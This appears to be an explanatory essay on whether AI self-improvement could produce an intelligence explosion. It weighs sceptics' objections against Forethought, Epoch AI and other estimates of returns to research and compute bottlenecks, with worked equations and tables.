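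Walsh argues, in one of what he considers his strongest objections, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. For example, the speech recognition systems that deep learning transformed did nothing to improve deep learning itself. People also find it much easier to improve at a particular skill than at learning in general. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points to Chalmers's argument that small improvements, repeated often enough, add up to superintelligence. As he notes, that argument assumes the proportionality thesis, so the reply depends on the claim in dispute.

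A better reply is that current language models can now write training code, which a speech recogniser cannot do. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was saying that Claude already helped to build more powerful AI. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Walsh's distinction is still useful for asking which parts of research AI has learned to do.

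Like Thorstad, Walsh expects diminishing returns. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that the further scientists get in understanding intelligence, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Yampolskiy largely agrees, and expects self-improvement to start with the easy gains and then slow down.

Finally, Walsh argues from the theory of computation that some problems get harder so quickly with size that even exponentially faster computers make little progress on them, and that others are undecidable, meaning no computer can solve them. He concedes that much of this theory concerns worst cases, while AI mostly relies on approximate methods that work well in practice. Human researchers face the same limits and have improved AI anyway. The theory rules out a machine that can solve every problem, but an intelligence explosion does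 not require one.

### Is intelligence one thing that can keep growing?

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, says in *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, an interview clip from AI Podcast, that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. In a 2017 essay, he argued that all intelligence is specialised, so an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being a human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

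In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that the theorem averages over every possible world, including those in which the past is no guide to the future, and that people don't live in one of those. His example is a coin that may be biased. One rule always puts the chance of heads at 73%, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts its estimate as tosses come in. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is ½ before the first toss and about ⅔ after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a few hundred tosses it predicts the 73% coin almost as well as the first rule does, and it can adjust to a 7% coin too. A person can learn a wider range of patterns and would notice a sequence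 that kept repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only estimate the chance of heads at about a third.

Generality therefore comes in degrees, even though nothing is perfectly general. Human brains work on the Moon, where no human ancestor lived.

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, since children who grow up without human culture never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without the centuries of recorded Go games and far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example is weaker evidence about fields where ideas take longer to score.

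None of this proves that one number can capture intelligence, or that it can rise without limit. Thorstad has some sympathy for objections like Chollet's but does not think they settle the matter. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, he suggests replacing "intelligence" with a combination of a hundred reasoning tests and benchmarks. He says that if AI far surpassed people on that combined score, being told that the score wasn't really intelligence would not be very reassuring.

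In another clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet uses science as a test case. He argues that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet its progress is not exploding, because each advance leaves some other part of the system as the bottleneck. The number of papers has soared, but he treats that as a measure of the resources going in. The comparison is evidence against the claim that a feedback loop must explode. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a developer with enough computers can copy a finished model at once, while scientists cannot turn a discovery directly into thousands of trained colleagues. The two sides' disagreement over Ava was about how much such copies would add.

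### A shorter burst

Several philosophers now defend more modest versions of the singularity hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as a strong one and much easier to defend, though they think the strong one deserves serious attention too. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more. It treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

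In an interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad was unimpressed by talk of a "weak" singularity. He said that until recently everyone agreed the singularity hypothesis meant accelerating growth to far beyond the human level. People may claim less, but he regards that as a different claim that needs its own arguments.

Thorstad is right about the older meaning, and the newer claim does need its own evidence, but his objections hardly weaken it. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A burst that carried AI through several years' worth of progress in one year, and then faded, would be consistent with everything he says about diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits.

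A shorter burst of improvement would also weaken Bostrom's argument that a single project could come to dominate the world, because that argument relies on a very fast rise to very great power. Thorstad points out that if AI improves more slowly or stops improving sooner, competitors have longer to catch up and everyone else has longer to react. Anyone who still predicts that one project will dominate must explain how it would keep its lead.

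### Which objections survive?

Nobody has answered Thorstad's complaint that the case for growth through several orders of magnitude is thin. His critics have shown how progress could accelerate despite falling returns, but not that it would continue for so long. The objection based on "no free lunch" fails. Walsh's evidence that AI does not improve AI is out of date, because AI now plays a growing part in AI research.

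Much of the remaining disagreement is about measurements. Whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress depends on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Fully automated research speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. One corrected estimate in *Rebooting the singularity* has a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42, so it includes both possibilities. Researchers would also have to find out how much useful work the ten-thousandth copy of a model does, and how soon a fixed supply of computing power limits what the copies can do.

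## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it die out?

To compare the growth of research effort with the growing difficulty of further progress, economists use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour, and the left-hand side is how fast *A* rises. A constant in front of the right-hand side would only set the units.

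The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work or having to wait for each other. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6.

The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *L*^λ/*A*^β. With a fixed team, each doubling of efficiency divides this rate by 2^β, so growth always slows when β is above zero. If β is 1, the second doubling takes twice as long as the first.

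Growth stays steady only if the team expands enough for *L*^λ to rise as fast as *A*^β. Each doubling of labour then yields λ/β doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is the return to research, *r*. Under steady growth, the total effort so far doubles as often as the team does, so *r* is the same whichever one we count.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, labour rises in proportion to efficiency, and in suitable units *L* = *A*. The equation becomes:

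d*A*/d*t* = *A*^λ · *A*^(1−β) = *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives a growth rate of *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and the growth rate rises as *A* rises. If they are equal, *r* is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, *r* is below 1 and the growth rate falls as *A* rises, but never reaches zero.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.8, *r* is 1.25, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings would be 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If β is 1.25, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

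| | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the first year | 4.5-fold | 4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 28.5 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 35 months | 60 months | 148 months |

After one year, the three cases are hard to tell apart, especially because the differences between them are much smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic efficiency. After three years, one process has improved a thousandfold and is about to go off the chart, while another is fading.

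The starting speed does not affect whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out. A developer that began with enough extra computers to halve the first doubling time would halve all the others too, so the ratio between them would stay the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model. It divides the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Extra money, computers or staff can speed up progress without changing the number. A feedback loop that has only just become self-sustaining may at first look like ordinary growth.

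### Why no real system reaches infinity

In the case with *r* = 1.25, the first twenty doublings take about 43 months and improve efficiency a millionfold. The remaining doublings, infinitely many, would all have to happen in the next three months. The fortieth would take less than a day, and later ones would take less time than any experiment. By then the equation no longer describes anything physical, because it assumes a discovery improves the researchers the moment they make it.

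A discovery improves the researchers only after a developer has built it into a new model. Burtsev shows that, because of this delay, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however fast the research goes. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, for instance, a small initial advantage can grow by at most 50% every six months.

Developers can shorten the cycle by accepting a smaller improvement in each new model. Training the largest models can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In an example from Forethought, a developer whose training becomes 30 times more efficient could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Progress could then keep speeding up, though more slowly than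 in the equation.

There must also be a limit to efficiency, since no algorithm will make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert. As AI approaches that limit, further research achieves less, and *r* falls towards zero. Once *r* drops below 1, progress slows down. An *r* above 1 today therefore predicts acceleration only for a time, and how much AI improves in that time depends on how far away the limit is.

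Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. Forethought gives the example of *r* = 0.7 with a first doubling of one month. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows roughly thirtyfold in the first year. That is perhaps as much as AI now gains in a year from better software and more computing power combined, and the systems improving this much would already be able to do all AI research.

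### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate *r*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 analysis, looked at how often efficiency had doubled for each doubling of human research effort. Much of their evidence came from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, who estimated *r* for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
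|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Each range covers 90% of the probability, except the one for chess, which is an approximate 95% interval. Only the range for satisfiability solvers lies entirely above 1, and that field has little to do with current AI.

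Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They then raised their estimate of *r* from 1.4 because it left out two kinds of progress. They thought that gains developers make after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, might double *r*, and that abilities earlier models had lacked altogether might double it again. As a rough check, they divided the yearly improvement of a typical algorithm of any kind on large problems, 28%, by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7%. This gave an *r* of 4. Their best guess was that *r* lies between 1 and 4.

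All of these gains came while researchers' computing power was growing. Eth and Davidson expected research to be less productive with a fixed stock of computers, so they cut their range to between 0.5 and 2. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was fairly likely if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened, but that it was impossible to be confident either way.

Most later estimates of *r* are also a little above 1. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, the highest being for language models. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

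### How large a burst?

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then asked how much progress such a loop would produce before it faded. They imagined a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its computing power stays fixed. Their answer depends mainly on three quantities.

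The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. The company has 900 times as much research labour, but progress speeds up by less than that because the researchers duplicate work and share the same computers for experiments. Davidson and Houlden use surveys of human AI researchers and a simple growth model to estimate that the speed-up is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

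They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2, which gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate further after the initial jump. They also assumed that *r* would fall by the same amount with every doubling and reach zero at the limit of what software can do.

They placed that limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated researchers, which means AI could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient at learning. They began with the human brain, which learns what an expert knows using perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation they assumed for training such an AI. They then listed ways to do better than the brain, such as learning from more experience. A person takes in roughly a billion pieces of experience in 30 years, which is very little for a brain with about a hundred thousand billion connections. They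 acknowledge that much of this is guesswork, and the gains would be far larger than any on record.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A "year of progress" is what AI has recently gained in a year from better software and more computing power together. They attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent rate.

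An initial speed-up of sixfold or more would be enough for that even if progress never accelerated afterwards, and the range Davidson and Houlden chose gives a speed-up that large a probability of about 60%. The first forecast therefore depends much more on the initial speed-up than on *r*. At the median values, software would double in about 11 days at first, and the next doubling would take only about 3% less time. Acceleration would end about a sixth of the way to the limit, when *r* had fallen from 1.2 to 1. Fitting ten years of progress into one would usually also require a high *r* and a distant limit. Davidson and Houlden did not expect thirty years of progress in one without a radically new approach to AI.

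### Adding up the feedback paths

The condition that *r* must exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the research it does. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition. They trace every path by which higher efficiency affects the speed of further improvement, and measure each link in a path by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each path and add up the products. Progress accelerates without outside help if the total is greater than 1.

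In the simple model, efficiency affects further progress both directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and by supplying labour, with an elasticity of λ. These elasticities add up to more than 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. In the first worked case, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the total is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. In the second, with λ = 1 and β = 1.25, it is −0.25 + 1 = 0.75.

The general condition also covers research that AI has only partly automated. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency produces models that add only 0.5% to a developer's total research effort, because people still do much of the work. Then *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. An estimate of *r* alone is therefore not enough to determine whether acceleration has begun, and Cunningham and colleagues' calibration for recent models depends on how much research each gain in capability adds. Progress can also feed back through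 wider loops, such as revenue from AI paying for more chips.

Burtsev applies the same reasoning to several developers at once. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, so each company's improvements would die out on their own. If each company's improvements help the other as much as itself, for instance through published papers or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.2. The industry can then be self-amplifying even though neither company is.

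The total can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could cause a burst of growth that ends when the easy improvements run out. For example, if the routines that run a model on its chips already use half of the chips' capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether a single *r* is enough. In the simple model, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. He finds this implausible because it means that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

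If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do slow down everything else. If only capability improves, developers spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each and shows that both must exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in his data. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and come from past AI development. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need.

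### Why the estimates are fragile

Estimates of *r* compare research output with research effort, and nobody measures either well. Researchers have measured effort by the number of scientists, papers or employees, but these counts don't reflect how good the researchers are or what they work on. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues would rather combine staff, experiments and AI labour, weighting each by what developers spend on it, but developers do not publish those figures.

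The choice can decide the answer. One common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If research effort grew as fast as staff numbers, *r* would be about 1.3. If it grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which has risen about 3.3-fold a year, *r* would be about 0.9. (Under steady growth, *r* is the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort.)

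Estimates of efficiency progress vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. With the same growth in staff, these imply values of *r* from about 0.5 to 2.7. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all his other inputs would remove 24%.

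Ideas also spread between fields and organisations. Modern language models use "residual connections", a design that became popular in image recognition. An estimate that counts only language researchers leaves out the people who did this earlier work. If the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, then total effort did too, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate; if it grew faster, the true *r* is lower.

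Most studies measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the number of copies a company can run as AI researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. The two may not improve together. Some new algorithms also work well only on very large models, so their benefits depend on growing computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that earlier analyses overlooked this, which may have made an intelligence explosion look too likely. Some also underestimated the rate of software progress, which had the opposite effect. Epoch AI could not say which error was larger.

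The main difficulty in estimating *r* is a lack of data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that frequent measurements of software progress over time are rare, so researchers often have to divide one average growth rate by another. The result is accurate only if efficiency has grown steadily. It is too high if that growth has been slowing and too low if it has been speeding up. Erdil and colleagues tested this method on computer chess, which had the best data of the fields they studied, and found that it probably overestimated *r* greatly. Their more careful estimate for chess was below 1.

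Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. They started from the same 1.4 for image recognition, doubled it to allow for more capable models, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the easy discoveries that people would make before full automation. Without the doubling, the same steps would have ended at about 0.6, and their median forecast would have been that progress slows after the initial jump.

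## Could a shortage of computing power, data or judgement stop it?

The simplest equations of self-improvement have one research input, labour, which full automation would make abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens to do a researcher's day of work. If models as good as top researchers cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But research also requires chips for testing ideas, months for training models, data, and judgement about what to try next. A shortage of any of these might leave most of the 20 million without useful work.

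### Experiments and the chips they run on

Developers usually have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works, and experiments use compute. Sceptics expect automated researchers to eventually make the best possible use of every chip, after which adding more researchers would achieve nothing. Since ideas also get harder to find, each discovery would then take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

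How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A building firm that can't get a mechanical digger can hire fifty people with shovels instead, but hiring a second driver for one digger adds nothing. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of machines, but if it is below 1, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. If σ is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, such as one driver per digger.

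Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates what the ceiling on software progress would be if computing power stayed fixed and AI labour grew without limit. For simplicity, it assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
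| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times today's pace, and one for American manufacturing implies about 6.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 yearly observations. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices:

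ln(*K*/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*p*) + a constant

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing power. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2.

This gave a σ of 2.58, so computing power and labour looked like good substitutes. But an experiment meant to guide the design of a huge model may itself have to be large. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts near-frontier experiments by dividing a company's research compute by the compute used to train its models. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

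The results conflict because the relative prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell. Companies also spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. When buyers spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are substituting it for something else, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

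The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. This is a particular problem for the near-frontier estimate, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the more optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. By Forethought's formula, a value of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300 times today's pace.

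Even without a ceiling, fixed computing power could stop progress from accelerating. If σ is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's equations imply that progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, *r* would have to exceed about 3, but the central estimates for AI are between 1.2 and 1.9.

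Forethought's main reply is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment takes. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, *r* again only has to exceed 1. The sceptic can answer that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for full training runs in the same proportion. A developer that always trains the largest model its computing power allows can therefore never run more near-frontier experiments.

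Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments matter so much. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments had been a hard bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, though growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden a weaker bottleneck.

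Researchers can also predict how a method will perform in a large model from its results in small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, a developer can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as models grew.

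Forethought also argues that estimates from manufacturing reflect the effect of adding workers, while automated AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey it cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Overall, Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

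Computing power is unlikely to stay fixed in practice. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for current growth to continue until 2030. But larger projects take longer to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year of delay. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by around 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035.

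### Gains that appear only at large scale

Computing power may also determine how useful a discovery is. By one widely used estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement.

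They then compared two designs at several sizes: the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gave a 352-fold gap. A better way of dividing computing power between larger models and more training text added a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. With smaller innovations included, the total gain was 3,360-fold, and the two larger changes accounted for 88% of its doublings.

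If this is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from the growth of computing power, and that part would stop if the growth did. An important discovery might also look mediocre in the small experiments that developers can run in large numbers. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever larger models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to standard Transformers.

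These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and researchers have spent much less effort on how best to scale up LSTMs. The analysis also stops in 2023, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because their computing power was growing. With a fixed supply, AI might look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that such algorithms would bring gains as large as the Transformer did. A frontier developer would also have a very large fixed supply, so the developer could still use any undiscovered algorithms that work well at that scale.

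### Training time

AI researchers have to wait for a model to finish training, however quickly they think. Epoch AI reports that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that would probably not be worthwhile.

If each new model took three months to train, a developer could train four in succession in a year. Each would have to bring two and a half years' worth of progress to fit ten years' worth into that year. But developers can upgrade a finished model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten both experiments and training runs. Developers would also have less reason to do long runs as progress sped up, because the model would be out of date by the time it was ready. Chan and colleagues find no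 direct evidence of how far such measures could go. Training time seems more likely to slow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one.

### Data

Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues report that its supply is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for AI that is better than they are.

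In mathematics and coding, training on problems that a program can check gets around this, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. AI can also help write the problems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 workshop where an employee of a frontier developer said he had used internal AI tools to create about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

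An AI system can produce data for AI research by changing a training method, running it and measuring the result. In biology, data often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data may therefore do less to stop AI from improving AI research than to stop those improvements from spreading to other fields.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of a training set is probably a one-off gain. Problems and exercises for later stages of training are easier to keep producing, and AI could automate much of that work.

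### Research judgement

Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get the chips. In 2025, AI was most useful for engineering. It has since made progress on the scientists' work, and Chan and colleagues report that in some situations it predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. But they note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

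If AI never learns to do some essential part of research, the work will go only as fast as people can do that part. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Human researchers would then remain central, even if AI did nearly everything they do today.

The usual reply is that AI will learn the remaining tasks before they slow progress for long. Chan and colleagues cite a growth model in which fast enough automation of software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

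Better judgement could also ease the shortage of computing power, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI does this, found that making a model think longer between experiments let it get the same results with about 28% less compute for experiments. But the margin of error on that saving included zero, and the total cost rose by 53%.

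### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to be uneven and to come in spurts. AI would bring the largest gains in work where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing new models. Once AI had worked through the easy parts, the rest would limit further progress.

Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need 10 times less computing power, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. If it needs 1,000 times less, the overall gain is still just under 2 times. Someone who measured only the improving process would wrongly conclude that an explosion was under way.

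A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. For example, chip-level routines that run at 50% efficiency can at most double their efficiency, which is less than eight months' progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that shows this pattern on a small scale. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about what later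 models can do.

Improvements that take little computing power to test may also add up to less than their separate gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they had tested in a small model, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The switch to the Transformer, by contrast, accounted for 72% of the total gain they estimated at 2023 scale, again counted in doublings. Much of its advantage appears only in large models, so this kind of advance takes a lot of computing power to test.

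A spurt of narrow progress might still broaden quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working only to raise benchmark scores could come across a method that lets models learn new tasks from very little data.

### Why experts disagree, and what could settle it

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took place in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants came from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a slower rise that levels off much earlier. The two groups often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas about how automation works.

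Each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. AI models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, which sceptics could take as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear. When AI automated more research tasks, these optimists could say that this would speed up the automation of the rest, while sceptics could reply that AI was doing the easy tasks first and would soon stall. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the matter in advance, because a bottleneck that nobody has seen may not exist or may not have taken effect yet.

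The results of a controlled experiment would be harder to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using AI labour would cost less and be closer to what an intelligence explosion involves. Developers could also ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This would be cheaper still but less reliable, and doubling the labour is too small a change to reveal a limit that appears only with much more labour. A good experiment would increase AI labour tenfold and then a hundredfold on the same chips.

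Researchers would also need to know whether small experiments can replace large ones. They could rank new algorithms by how well they work in small models, then train much larger models to see whether the ranking holds. To separate the effect of data from that of algorithms, they could train models with old algorithms on new data and with new algorithms on old data. Only a few companies have enough chips to run these tests at full scale.

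An intelligence explosion from software alone would look very unlikely if a hundred times as much AI labour produced only two or three times as much progress, and the methods that ranked best in small experiments didn't rank best in large models. But a shortage of computing power would no longer be a strong objection if progress kept rising with labour, and ever smaller experiments predicted what would work in the largest models.

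## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

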